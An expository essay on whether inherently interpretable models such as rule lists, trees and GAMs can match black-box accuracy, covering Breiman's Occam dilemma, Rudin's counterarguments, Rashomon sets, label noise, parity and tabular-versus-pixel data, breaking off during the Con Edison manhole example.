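# Whether inherently interpretable models can match black-box accuracy

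## What the dispute is about

Machine-learning models range from short lists of rules that a person can check by hand to neural networks with billions of weights, too many for anyone to check that way. Larger models often predict better, so anyone who builds a model for a hospital or a court may have to choose between one that people can read and one that makes fewer mistakes. Researchers have disagreed for 25 years about how often this choice is necessary and how much accuracy is lost by choosing the readable model.

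A *black box* is a model that is too complicated for a person to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives COMPAS as an example of secrecy. COMPAS is a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It is based on more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it does not publish the formula. A deep neural network is a black box because it is too complicated to follow, even if anyone can download its weights.

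An *inherently interpretable model* is so constrained in form that people can follow its computation without a second model to explain it. Rudin's example is a list of three rules from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short if-then lists. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS.

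A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black box that a separate method or model produces after training. Journalists at ProPublica, for instance, fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin rejects this inference because one model can match another's outputs while using different inputs.

### What it means to read a model

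Hardly anyone would argue over whether a model with three rules is "interpretable", but the word takes on different meanings when applied to larger models. Lipton (2016) distinguished these meanings in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

The strictest definition of interpretability is *simulatability*, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. For a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, this could mean working through a single prediction or the whole tree. A tree with four thousand leaves may need only a dozen questions to reach any one of them, so a person can easily work out a single prediction without understanding the whole tree.

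*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. A decision-tree branch that tests whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150 has such a meaning, unlike a branch on an anonymous column. Lipton warns against trusting these meanings too far. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age or weak immunity.

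*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure alone. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges on a unique solution, but have no such guarantee for deep networks.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats these properties as nested, so that a model simple enough to work by hand also has understandable parts and a transparent algorithm. This seems oversimplified, because anyone can apply a short rule list to columns named V1 and V2 without knowing what either column stands for. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, still sorts its candidates by this scheme and caps the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable.

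No type of model is automatically readable. Lipton notes that a deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Räz (2024), in the philosophical study *ML interpretability*, treats readability as a matter of degree that falls as the number of inputs grows. According to Räz, linear models are so readable to begin with because each weight shows how strongly an input counts, the contributions add up, and the same change in an input always has the same effect. A *generalized additive model* (GAM) also adds up the contributions, but it learns a curve for each input, so the effect of a change can depend on the input's starting value.

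Räz distinguishes understanding a trained model from understanding how training produced it. The dispute over accuracy is about the trained model, because that is what a judge or a doctor has to use. Algorithmic transparency, which means understanding the training process, is therefore not enough on its own. Training a linear model is about as well understood as training gets, but no one can read the result if the model uses ten thousand anonymous columns. It also matters a good deal which models count as interpretable, since someone who accepts generalized additive models (GAMs) has far more flexible models to choose from than someone who accepts only linear ones.

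### How to measure accuracy

An algorithm fits a model to *training data*, and the analyst checks the model's predictions on *test data* held back from fitting. *Accuracy* is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For numerical outcomes, *RMSE*, or root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared prediction error, and lower is better. The *accuracy gap* is the difference in test performance between the best interpretable model and the best black box on the same problem.

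Raw accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, analysed data on 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting survival for every patient, which requires no learning, gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, had an error of 17.4%, only 3.2 percentage points below that baseline. A random forest had an error of 12.3%.

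### Breiman's dilemma, DARPA's curve and Rudin's "myth"

Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician, helped invent CART, the standard decision-tree algorithm of the time, and then the random forest. A forest consists of perhaps 100 trees, each trained on a slightly altered copy of the data and limited to a few randomly chosen inputs at each split. The trees then vote on the answer. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma.

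The grades were based on a comparison across ten data sets. The table shows the percentage of test cases each method got wrong on six of them.

| Data set | Single CART tree | Random forest | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 1.1 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 8.4 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
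| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 10.9 |

The forest was more accurate than the single tree on every dataset, but the margins varied widely. On diabetes, a clinic would barely notice the difference. On handwritten digits, where the inputs are 256 grey-scale pixels, the single tree made almost three times as many errors. The gap was also large on glass, which has only nine inputs, so the large gaps did not come only from pixel data. The breast cancer gap seems modest at three percentage points, but the forest made half as many errors, so how large a gap looks depends on how it is measured.

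Breiman advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote. To get that information from a random forest, he scrambled one input at a time and recorded how much the error rose, which would now be called a post-hoc explanation.

Bruce Hoadley disagreed in one of the published comments on the paper, drawing on his work at Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company. He had built an additive scorecard there from 27 characteristics of each borrower. It slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same test sample, and none of the interactions he tried to add improved it. Hoadley said he could not promise this for every data set. Breiman replied that the Fair Isaac method was an exception. Neither man's evidence could settle the point, because Hoadley reported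 on one data set and Breiman's ten-way comparison did not include a scorecard.

The trade-off then became close to official doctrine. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US military's research agency, asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. At a briefing the next day, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented a chart that plotted families of models by accuracy and explainability but was not based on data. Rudin complains that the axes have no units and questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network.

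DARPA labelled the slide "notional", and the programme's purpose was to fund methods that would improve on the curve. Turek's later briefing for the agency, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, kept the label and dated the models on the chart to about 2016. The chart is evidence only of what people in the field believed.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is a modest claim, because a single problem without a gap would establish it. She makes a stronger claim about structured data with meaningful features, which are inputs a person can name, such as age or income. Once the analyst has prepared such data well, she holds, there is often no significant difference in performance between deep networks, boosted trees or random forests and much simpler classifiers. For computer vision, she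 claims only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a model without losing accuracy.

Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy, citing a project to predict electrical failures under New York City. On a fixed version of the data, algorithms differed by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when engineers could read the models, spot errors in the data and help correct them. This is a good reason to fit a readable model early on, but a weaker reason to deploy one, since a black box trained on the corrected data would presumably improve too. However, Rudin reports that the most accurate predictors her team found were sparse models, which use few inputs.

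In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argued that Breiman plausibly meant only linear models and CART trees when he wrote about "simple" models in 2001. A linear model must assume that the risk of reoffending changes at a constant rate with age, but the real risk falls and then levels off, which a GAM can learn. CART chooses its splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Breiman saw that CART trees predicted only moderately well and, in Rudin's reading, wrongly attributed this to trees in general rather than to CART's method.

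This reading fits the table above, where every entry in the single-tree column comes from CART. Rudin concedes that neural networks dominate vision and language, where the right answer is rarely a matter of chance. She limits her claim to problems with noisy outcomes, where many different models tend to do about equally well and some of them are likely to be simple. The dispute continues. Rudin again described the trade-off as unnecessary and often wrong in her keynote at the 2026 analytics conference of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

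### When a constraint costs accuracy

There is a reason to expect some cost before running any experiment. To insist on interpretability is to rule models out, and ruling models out can never improve the best one available. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, put this formally and avoided having to define interpretability at all. They take a class of models $\mathcal{H}$ and let $\mathcal{H}_I$ be whichever part of it people judge to be interpretable. If $R^\star$ stands for the lowest error rate that any model in a class can achieve on new cases, then

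$$R^\star(\mathcal{H}) \le R^\star(\mathcal{H}_I).$$

On this measure, someone who uses only interpretable models can at best match black-box accuracy.

The inequality concerns the best model in each class, however, and an analyst with limited data rarely ends up with that model. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split the error of a fitted model into two parts. *Approximation error* is the lowest error possible in the class, and *estimation error* is how far the fitted model falls short of it. A larger class has more ways to mistake chance patterns in the training data for real ones, so its estimation error tends to be larger. Writing $E$ for estimation error, the readable model's extra error is

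$$[R^\star(\mathcal{H}_I) - R^\star(\mathcal{H})] - [E(\mathcal{H}) - E(\mathcal{H}_I)].$$

The first bracket is the error the constraint adds, and the second is the error it removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible black box errs on 10% of cases and the best possible readable model on 11%. With a thousand training cases, the fitted black box might land three points above its optimum and the fitted readable model one point above its own, so the readable model would have the lower error rate, 12% against 13%. With a million cases, both shortfalls shrink towards zero, and the black box has the lower error rate by about a point.

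Breiman's hepatitis data show the same effect on a small scale. Logistic regression had an error of 17.4% with all 19 inputs. With only one of the two inputs that the forest ranked most important, its error fell to 15.7%, which closed a third of the gap with the forest. This is limited evidence, because 1.7% of 155 patients is fewer than three people and the forest's ranking came from the same data.

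The inequality also assumes that the readable models are a subset of the others, and in many real comparisons they are not. Hoadley's scorecard was not a special case of his colleague's network, so there was no mathematical guarantee that the network would be at least as accurate. In such comparisons, the guarantee holds only if the analyst can choose from both kinds of model.

Finding the best model under a constraint can be much harder than finding a good one without it. Dziugaite and colleagues give a case in which learning a short logical formula from data is computationally intractable while learning a longer one is feasible. If an analyst stops such a search early, the accuracy gap they measure will be partly due to the algorithm. CART doesn't search exhaustively by design, so its error on each of Breiman's data sets is best read as an upper bound on the error of the best tree of that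 size. The table doesn't show how much a better search would reduce that error, and Rudin's reply to Breiman depends heavily on the answer.

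## Judging from the noise in the outcomes whether a simple model can be enough

Finding the best short tree or rule list can take a lot of computing, so it helps to know beforehand whether a good one probably exists. According to Rudin, that depends mostly on *label noise*, the randomness in an outcome that remains even when all the inputs are known. Whether a photograph contains a chair can be determined from the photograph, so the label has almost no noise. Two people with identical criminal records may behave differently after release, so even a perfect model would often be wrong. Rudin makes her claim about simple models only for noisy problems, and she thinks the two kinds of problem are different enough to count as separate subfields of machine learning.

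### Many models, nearly the same accuracy

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared how well seven kinds of model predicted loan default from 23 features of a person's credit history, using data from FICO. Test accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for an interpretable model that combines several small scorecards. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, and a single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

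The models reached that result by relying on different features. Scrambling an outside risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by only 2%. Scrambling how much of their revolving credit people had used raised the loss by 3% for the trees and 23% for logistic regression. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

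Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the effect into something measurable. Let $\hat L(f)$ be the average loss of model $f$ on the training data, and let $\hat f$ be the model in class $\mathcal F$ with the lowest loss. The *Rashomon set* contains every model within a margin $\theta$ of it:

$$\hat R_{set}(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

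The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to this set. For a finite class,

$$\hat R_{ratio}(\mathcal F,\theta)=\frac{|\hat R_{set}(\mathcal F,\theta)|}{|\mathcal F|},$$

and for an infinite class, volumes replace the counts. The ratios are minute. In their experiments, Semenova and colleagues counted $10^{-37}$ percent as large. But the classes are enormous. Thirteen yes-or-no features allow about $2.7\times10^{20}$ different decision trees of up to four levels, so if only one in a trillion were good, that would still be about 265 million good trees.

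The analyst should choose $\theta$ according to how small a difference in accuracy the test data can detect. A model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ test cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 68% accuracy on 1,000 cases, that is about 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 65% to 71% and a great many models are too close to tell apart. At 98% accuracy on the same number of cases, the standard error is only 0.4 points, and far fewer models are that close.

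Ties like this are partly due to the small size of the test set. With 100,000 cases, the standard error at 68% accuracy falls to 0.15 points, which would be small enough to separate some of the tied models. Comparing two models on the same cases also helps. If their predictions differ on 10% of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about one point.

### The packing argument

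A large Rashomon set is useful if some of the models in it are simple. Semenova and colleagues consider a complex class $\mathcal F_2$ and a simpler class $\mathcal F_1$ inside it. For example, $\mathcal F_2$ could be all linear models and $\mathcal F_1$ those with a few whole-number weights. The distance between two models is a measure of how far their outputs differ across the inputs. The argument then goes as follows:

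1. Assume that every model in the Rashomon set of $\mathcal F_2$ has a simple model within distance $\delta$.
2. Fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ as possible inside the Rashomon set. A ball here means all the models within $\delta$ of the one at its centre.
3. By the assumption, each ball contains at least one simple model.
4. The balls don't overlap, so these simple models are all different. They also lie in the Rashomon set, so each is nearly as accurate as the best model.

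The number of good simple models is therefore at least the number of balls, which mathematicians call the *packing number*. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, meaning that for some constant $K$, moving a model by a distance $\delta$ changes its loss by at most $K\delta$. Without smoothness, a simple model could be very close to a good one and still predict badly.

The argument here depends more on the approximation assumption than on the size of the Rashomon set. The best complex model is in the set, so it too has a simple neighbour, whose loss is at most $K\delta$ higher. If $\delta$ is small, that neighbour is a good simple model, even if there are few other good models. Size matters more when the simple models lie far apart, because a large ball of good models can still contain one of them.

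Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, and the "simple" models are drawn at random from all 100,000. With 526 draws, there is a 99% chance that the best simple model comes with a guarantee of near-optimal performance. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156 draws. They admit that the example is artificial. Readable models are not chosen at random, and they might all be in a part of the class that contains no good models. The guarantee also depends on true error rates, which an analyst can never observe directly.

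They then estimated the Rashomon ratio for 38 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of test problems, by sampling 250,000 seven-level trees per split of the data. They also ran five algorithms on each data set, with logistic regression and CART as the simple ones. Wherever the ratio was large, all five performed within about five points of each other. This fits the theory, but five points is a wide margin, since half of the gaps in Breiman's table are no larger than that. The algorithms also performed similarly on some data sets with small ratios, so similar performance does not imply a large ratio.

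### From noise to simpler models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a four-step explanation of why Rashomon ratios should be large for data about people.

**Noise makes the loss more variable.** Suppose that chance flips a share $\rho$ of the labels. A model that used to err on a share $e$ of cases now errs on

$$(1-2\rho)\,e+\rho$$

of them, on average. With 20% noise, an error rate of 10% becomes 26%. The loss on a single case is either 0 or 1, and its variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

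**Variable losses make training results less trustworthy.** For a finite class, with probability at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is a small chance of failure and no longer a distance), every model whose true error is close to the best satisfies

$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\le\frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}.$$

The left side is the amount by which true error exceeds training error, $|R|$ is the number of such models, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among their losses, and $n$ is the number of training cases. More noise increases $\sigma^2$, which loosens the bound.

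**The analyst switches to a smaller class of models.** *Cross-validation*, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a check, reveals the overfitting. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four real data sets by flipping up to 25% of the labels and using cross-validation to choose the depth of a CART tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise rose. When they did the same with boosted trees, the chosen number of trees fell too.

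**The smaller class has a larger Rashomon ratio.** Semenova and colleagues prove that, for decision trees on yes-or-no features, each extra level adds bad trees faster than good ones. Their proof assumes, among other things, that every leaf of every good tree is right by a clear margin. Across 19 data sets, the ratio fell as trees grew from one level to seven and as linear models went from one nonzero weight to four. The packing argument then suggests that an even simpler class may also do well.

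The ratio in the fourth step compares each model only with the best of its own class, so a small class can have a large ratio and still be poor as a whole. The evidence that the small class is good enough comes from cross-validation in the third step. That step can also stop well short of a readable model. For example, an ensemble of 50 boosted trees is simpler than one of 150 but is still a black box. Because $n$ is in the denominator of the bound, the pressure to simplify also weakens as data accumulate, even if the outcomes are as noisy as before.

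Noise also creates ties more directly. By the formula in the first step, it multiplies the difference between any two models' error rates by $1-2\rho$. With 20% noise, error rates of 10% and 15% become 26% and 29%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. More models therefore fit within a fixed margin $\theta$. Semenova and colleagues observed this on 12 data sets, from puzzles with just over 120 rows to the FICO data with 10,459. They listed every good tree up to four levels deep, and the number of good trees rose on average as they flipped more labels.

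They acknowledge that the link between noise and Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these. Even so, they call it a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate on noisy data. Their results support a narrower claim, that noise shrinks any existing accuracy gap. The section on tabular data examines whether accuracy tables for real data support the stronger claim.

### A pattern that noise does not simplify

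Rudin and colleagues point out that Rashomon sets can be tiny when a complicated function generates the labels without noise. One example is the parity of ten bits, where the inputs are ten switches, each on or off with equal chance, and the label is 1 if an odd number are on. The usual readable models fail on this problem even though the labels have no noise.

An additive model learns a separate contribution from each switch. But whichever way a switch is set, exactly half of the patterns with that setting are odd, so every contribution is zero and the fitted model predicts 50% for everyone. Searching directly for the most accurate additive rule, instead of using the usual training method, could do slightly better. Predicting "odd" whenever at least five switches are on is right for 638 of the 1,024 patterns, or 62%, and no additive score with a single cut-off is more accurate.

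A decision tree can represent the parity of ten switches, but it needs $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves. A leaf reached after checking nine or fewer switches contains as many odd patterns as even ones, so every path must check all ten.

The packing argument does not apply, because no small tree or additive model comes close to parity. Adding noise doesn't rescue it:

| Share of labels flipped | Best possible accuracy | Best additive rule | Gap (points) |
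| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 62% | 38 |
| 10% | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| 20% | 80% | 57% | 23 |
| 40% | 60% | 52% | 8 |

The gap shrinks as the formula predicts, but a test on 1,000 cases would probably still detect it at 40% noise. This is a problem for Rudin and colleagues' suggestion that the type of data and the level of noise are enough to tell whether a simple model will do. An analyst also needs some reason to believe that the underlying pattern is simple. A simple pattern is plausible for reoffending or loan default, since risk tends to rise or fall fairly smoothly with age or debt, and few real tabular datasets resemble parity.

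A lack of noise doesn't always mean a large gap in accuracy between simple and black-box models, either. Rudin and colleagues cite MNIST, a noiseless data set of handwritten digits, on which almost any method does well because the classes lie far apart. This seems a little overstated for single trees, since Breiman's CART tree misclassified 17.1% of a similar set of digits.

### Theorems on the price of interpretability

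*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) treats the accuracy gap as accuracy given up for interpretability, a loss that arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Theorists have tried to work out when there is no loss.

Dziugaite and colleagues give a reason why noise should affect whether a simple model can be enough. The usual guarantee is that estimation error shrinks like $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $C$ measures the capacity of the model class and $m$ is the number of training cases. If some model in the class makes almost no errors, the guarantee can improve to $C/m$. With $C=100$ and $m=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the first rate gives an error of ten percentage points and the second gives one. So when the outcomes have little noise, a black box's flexibility may add very little estimation error, while a simple class that can't fit the pattern has a higher minimum error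 and still gets only the slower rate.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, asked how deep a decision tree must be to imitate a fixed yes-or-no rule, such as the decisions of a neural network. The tree may use only tests from some simple family. They proved that for simple enough families there are exactly three possibilities:

- Trees built from those tests cannot approximate the rule to arbitrary accuracy.
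- Trees can get as close as anyone likes, but no formula based on the desired accuracy limits how deep they must be.
- One fixed depth is enough for every data distribution and every level of accuracy.

Their example is a disc in the plane, with points inside labelled 1 and points outside labelled 0. If every test in a decision tree is a vertical line, the tree gives a point in the disc the same label as a point directly above it. If the tests can be lines at any angle, a tree can approximate the disc, but the closer the data lie to the disc's edge, the deeper the tree must be. If there is an empty band around the edge, a polygon fits inside the band and a tree of fixed depth classifies every point correctly.

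Surprisingly, no rule falls in between, with a necessary depth that rises slowly as the accuracy target rises. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the fixed depth is small, though. Ten-bit parity belongs to the most favourable group because ten levels are always enough, but its tree still has 1,024 leaves. In a more general version of the result, if three-level trees can always get at least 60% of cases right, the bound guarantees 95% accuracy only with a tree several hundred levels deep, though a much shallower one may exist.

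Bressan and colleagues also assume a fixed rule with no noise, so their result applies more directly to copying a black box than to learning from real outcomes. They prove only that a tree exists and don't show how to find it. The packing argument has the same limitation.

An example from Dziugaite and colleagues shows that the limitation matters in practice. They consider formulas with three alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". Even when such a formula fits the data perfectly, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find one, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. An efficient algorithm can find an equivalent rule by combining clauses of three conditions each, but with 20 inputs there are up to 64,000 clauses to choose from. Still, algorithms for short rules and trees, which a later section covers, often succeed on real data.

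### Estimating the noise first

The easiest way to judge the noise is to consider how the outcome comes about. Outcomes that depend on what people will do next year, or on events that nobody recorded, are bound to be noisy. There is probably little noise if a competent person could work out the label from the inputs.

The next step is to fit several standard models of different kinds. Rudin and colleagues recommend starting with black boxes to set a baseline, then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods. If a linear model, a random forest and a neural network all reach about the same accuracy on both training and test data, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. This is only a hint, because the 2019 experiments by Semenova and colleagues also found similar accuracy across models on some data sets where the measured Rashomon ratio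 was small.

Ties can also mislead when every model misses the same pattern. On parity with 20% noise, an additive model and boosted trees six levels deep would both do little better than guessing, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the outcome was nearly random.

Rows with identical inputs offer a check that doesn't depend on any model. If each label has the same chance $\eta$ of being wrong, two such rows will have different outcomes with probability

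$$d=2\eta(1-\eta).$$

If 32% of matching pairs have different outcomes, for example, then $\eta$ is 20% and no model that uses those columns can be expected to exceed 80% accuracy. In the parity example, the analyst would find the 80% ceiling immediately. Continuous columns such as income rarely produce exact matches, so the analyst has to pair similar rows instead. That tends to overstate the noise, because some pairs have different outcomes as a result of the remaining differences between their rows.

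The ceiling applies only to the columns in the table, and a new measurement can raise it. If the best black box is close to the ceiling and a simple model is close behind, more complexity can add little accuracy. If every model is far below the ceiling, the inputs contain a pattern that none of them has found. One well-chosen feature may then help more than a larger model. For example, a column that recorded whether the number of "on" switches was odd would reduce the parity tree from 1,024 leaves to two.

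## Judging from the form of the inputs: named features or raw pixels and text

A small tree cannot solve the parity table, but adding one column makes the problem trivial, so a small tree's accuracy depends heavily on what the columns already contain. In 2018 Rudin based her claim about simple models mainly on meaningful features, but by 2025 she was putting more weight on noisy outcomes. The two explanations are easy to confuse because tables about people usually have both named columns and noisy outcomes.

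### Why a rule about pixels is hard to read

One of the CORELS rules predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. A judge knows what a prior offence is, can check the number against the court file, and may object that the rule ignores how serious the offences were.

A rule for grey photographs of 100 by 100 pixels might predict "dog" if pixel 4,017, the 17th pixel in the 41st row, is brighter than some threshold. That pixel may fall on an ear in one photograph and on grass in the next, and turning the camera slightly moves the ear to a different pixel. The brightness at a fixed position therefore has no constant meaning, unlike a count of prior offences, which means the same thing in every row of the court data.

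In Lipton's terms, the pixel rule is simulatable but not decomposable. People can apply it but can't tell whether it is sensible. Making it sparser doesn't help, because using fewer pixels doesn't make them more meaningful. The sparser rule will probably also predict worse, since no small set of pixels contains much of the evidence for a dog.

In tables, a few columns often contain most of the evidence. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, removed columns from numerical tables, starting with the least important. Boosted trees lost little accuracy with up to half of the columns gone. Sparsity therefore reduces accuracy fairly little on such tables, and it leaves people with fewer columns to check.

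Text falls between named features and raw pixels. A short list of weighted words is much easier to read than a short list of pixels, but a word's meaning depends on its neighbours, as in "fire" and "no fire". Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that the columns of a table have no such neighbours. Swapping two columns loses no information. A network designed to exploit word order or pixel layout has no comparable structure to use in a table, which helps models that treat each column separately stay competitive.

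### Building features and combining them

A model that predicts from raw data must first turn the data into quantities that bear on the outcome, and then combine those quantities into a prediction. In a table of hospital records, people and instruments have already done most of the first step. A nurse has measured blood pressure, a laboratory has measured creatinine, and a cardiologist may have looked at a heart tracing and entered "atrial fibrillation". A network that receives the tracing itself, as thousands of voltage readings, has to do both steps.

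A standard image classifier's last layer is a linear model, much like logistic regression, and the earlier layers compute its inputs. Any advantage over a linear model on raw pixels must therefore come from those computed features. Researchers often freeze the earlier layers and train a new linear classifier on their output. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a linear classifier classifies roughly 40% of images correctly from raw pixels and well over 90% from the frozen features of a large pretrained network.

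The second classifier is still part of a black box, because a weight on feature 311 of a network is hardly easier to interpret than a weight on pixel 4,017. Later sections cover attempts to get named features, including concept bottleneck models for images, features written by language models for text, and lists of objects instead of pixels for games.

Putting pixels into columns doesn't turn them into useful features. In *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks*, Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues (2026) gave TabPFN v3 handwritten digits, small photographs, and French and German words as rows of a table. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that predicts on a new one without retraining. It had no explicit information about which pixels or letters were adjacent, yet in some cases it was about as accurate as methods designed for the task. A black box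 can evidently build useful features from such a table, but that is no reason to think a short rule over the same columns would work.

An analyst who has both raw data and a table of named columns can measure the two jobs separately. Let $B$ stand for the accuracy of the best black box and $I$ for that of the best interpretable model. Then

$$B_{\text{raw}}-I_{\text{table}}=(B_{\text{raw}}-B_{\text{table}})+(I^{\ast}),\qquad I^{\ast}=B_{\text{table}}-I_{\text{table}}.$$

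The first bracket is what the black box gains from building its own features, and $I^{\ast}$ is what it gains from combining the existing ones better. In an invented example, a network reaches 88% accuracy with heart tracings and 81% with the hospital's columns alone, while a scorecard reaches 80% with those columns. Seven of the eight points between the network and the scorecard come from information in the tracings that the columns lack. A more complicated model of the same columns could recover only one point, but adding a new measurement suggested by a cardiologist might recover several.

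### Mixing up the columns

Grinsztajn and colleagues also tested whether it matters that a table has its original columns. They had compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 tables, using at most 10,000 training rows in the main comparison, and the tree ensembles did better. They then *rotated* the numerical classification tables at random, which replaces every column with a weighted mixture of all of them. For example, if $a$ is age and $p$ is the number of prior arrests, both on standardised scales, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

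$$u=\frac{a+p}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{p-a}{\sqrt2}.$$

No information is lost, since $a$ and $p$ can be calculated from $u$ and $v$. But the test $a>1$ has become $u-v>\sqrt2$, a diagonal boundary. A tree that tests one column at a time can only approximate it with a staircase of many small splits. An ordinary neural network doesn't have this problem, because its first layer takes weighted sums of the columns.

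After rotation, the ranking reversed and the networks outperformed the tree ensembles. The best network was a ResNet, a plain type of network, and its accuracy was essentially the same as before rotation.

Grinsztajn and colleagues connect this to useless columns. They cite a theorem by Andrew Ng that, in the worst case, a learning method unaffected by rotation needs a number of training cases that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Intuitively, the method has to recover the original columns before it can discard the useless ones. The experiments fit this explanation. Adding columns of random numbers hurt ResNets more than tree ensembles, and rotation did less damage to models other than ResNets when the less important half of the columns had been removed first.

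All of these models are black boxes, so the experiment doesn't measure the accuracy gap. But small trees, rule lists and GAMs also rely on individual columns, and rotation would presumably hurt them at least as much. Ordinary logistic regression would predict exactly as well as before but become much harder to read, because a model that used three of 50 columns would generally need all 50 after rotation.

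Later work mostly agrees. *TabPFN* (2022), the paper on the model's first version, reports that boosted trees were highly sensitive to rotation. TabPFN was less sensitive, but it too predicted better from the original columns than from rotated ones. *Back To The Roots* (2023) applies the same reasoning to particle-physics data, where the original columns are physical quantities.

Named columns don't guarantee a smooth pattern, however. When Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the outcomes in the training data, tree ensembles became much less accurate and neural networks hardly changed. This suggests that the real patterns contain jumps, which trees can learn and networks tend to miss. The result is more encouraging for readable models built from thresholds than for linear ones. But the benchmark probably contains too few smooth tables, because it excludes any on which logistic regression came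 within 5% of both a ResNet and boosted trees.

### The manholes of New York

Rudin's main example of the value of named features is a project with Con Edison, New York's power company, to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. The company wanted to inspect and repair the most dangerous ones first. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) reports that Manhattan alone has about 53,000 manholes. The records for them go back to the 1880s, and nobody had designed them for prediction.

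Much of the work went into working out what the records referred to. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* describes how Rudin, Waltz and colleagues matched cables to manholes. Matching identifiers directly worked for only about half of the cable records. The team raised the share to about three quarters by standardising the spelling, allowing for neighbouring block codes, and using the fact that main cables have a limited length. About 5% of the matched cables were impossibly long, which the team used to look for further mistakes.

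The history of past fires came from trouble tickets, notes that dispatchers typed during emergencies. The dispatchers had written "service box", a type of underground structure, in at least 38 ways. At first, the team used each ticket's code for the type of trouble to decide which events were serious. A later study found that the codes disagreed with experts' reading of the tickets, so the team replaced the codes with features of the text, such as the length of the ticket and whether it mentioned cable sizes, a sign that workers had replaced a cable. The team also switched to predicting events within a year, because predicting them within 60 days proved almost impossible when insulation can take months or years to break down.

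The final model was a weighted sum of named features,

$$f(x)=\sum_j \lambda_j h_j(x),$$

where $h_j(x)$ might be the number of past events at manhole $x$ and $\lambda_j$ is its weight. The training method concentrated on getting the top of the ranking right, since those were the manholes that inspectors would visit.

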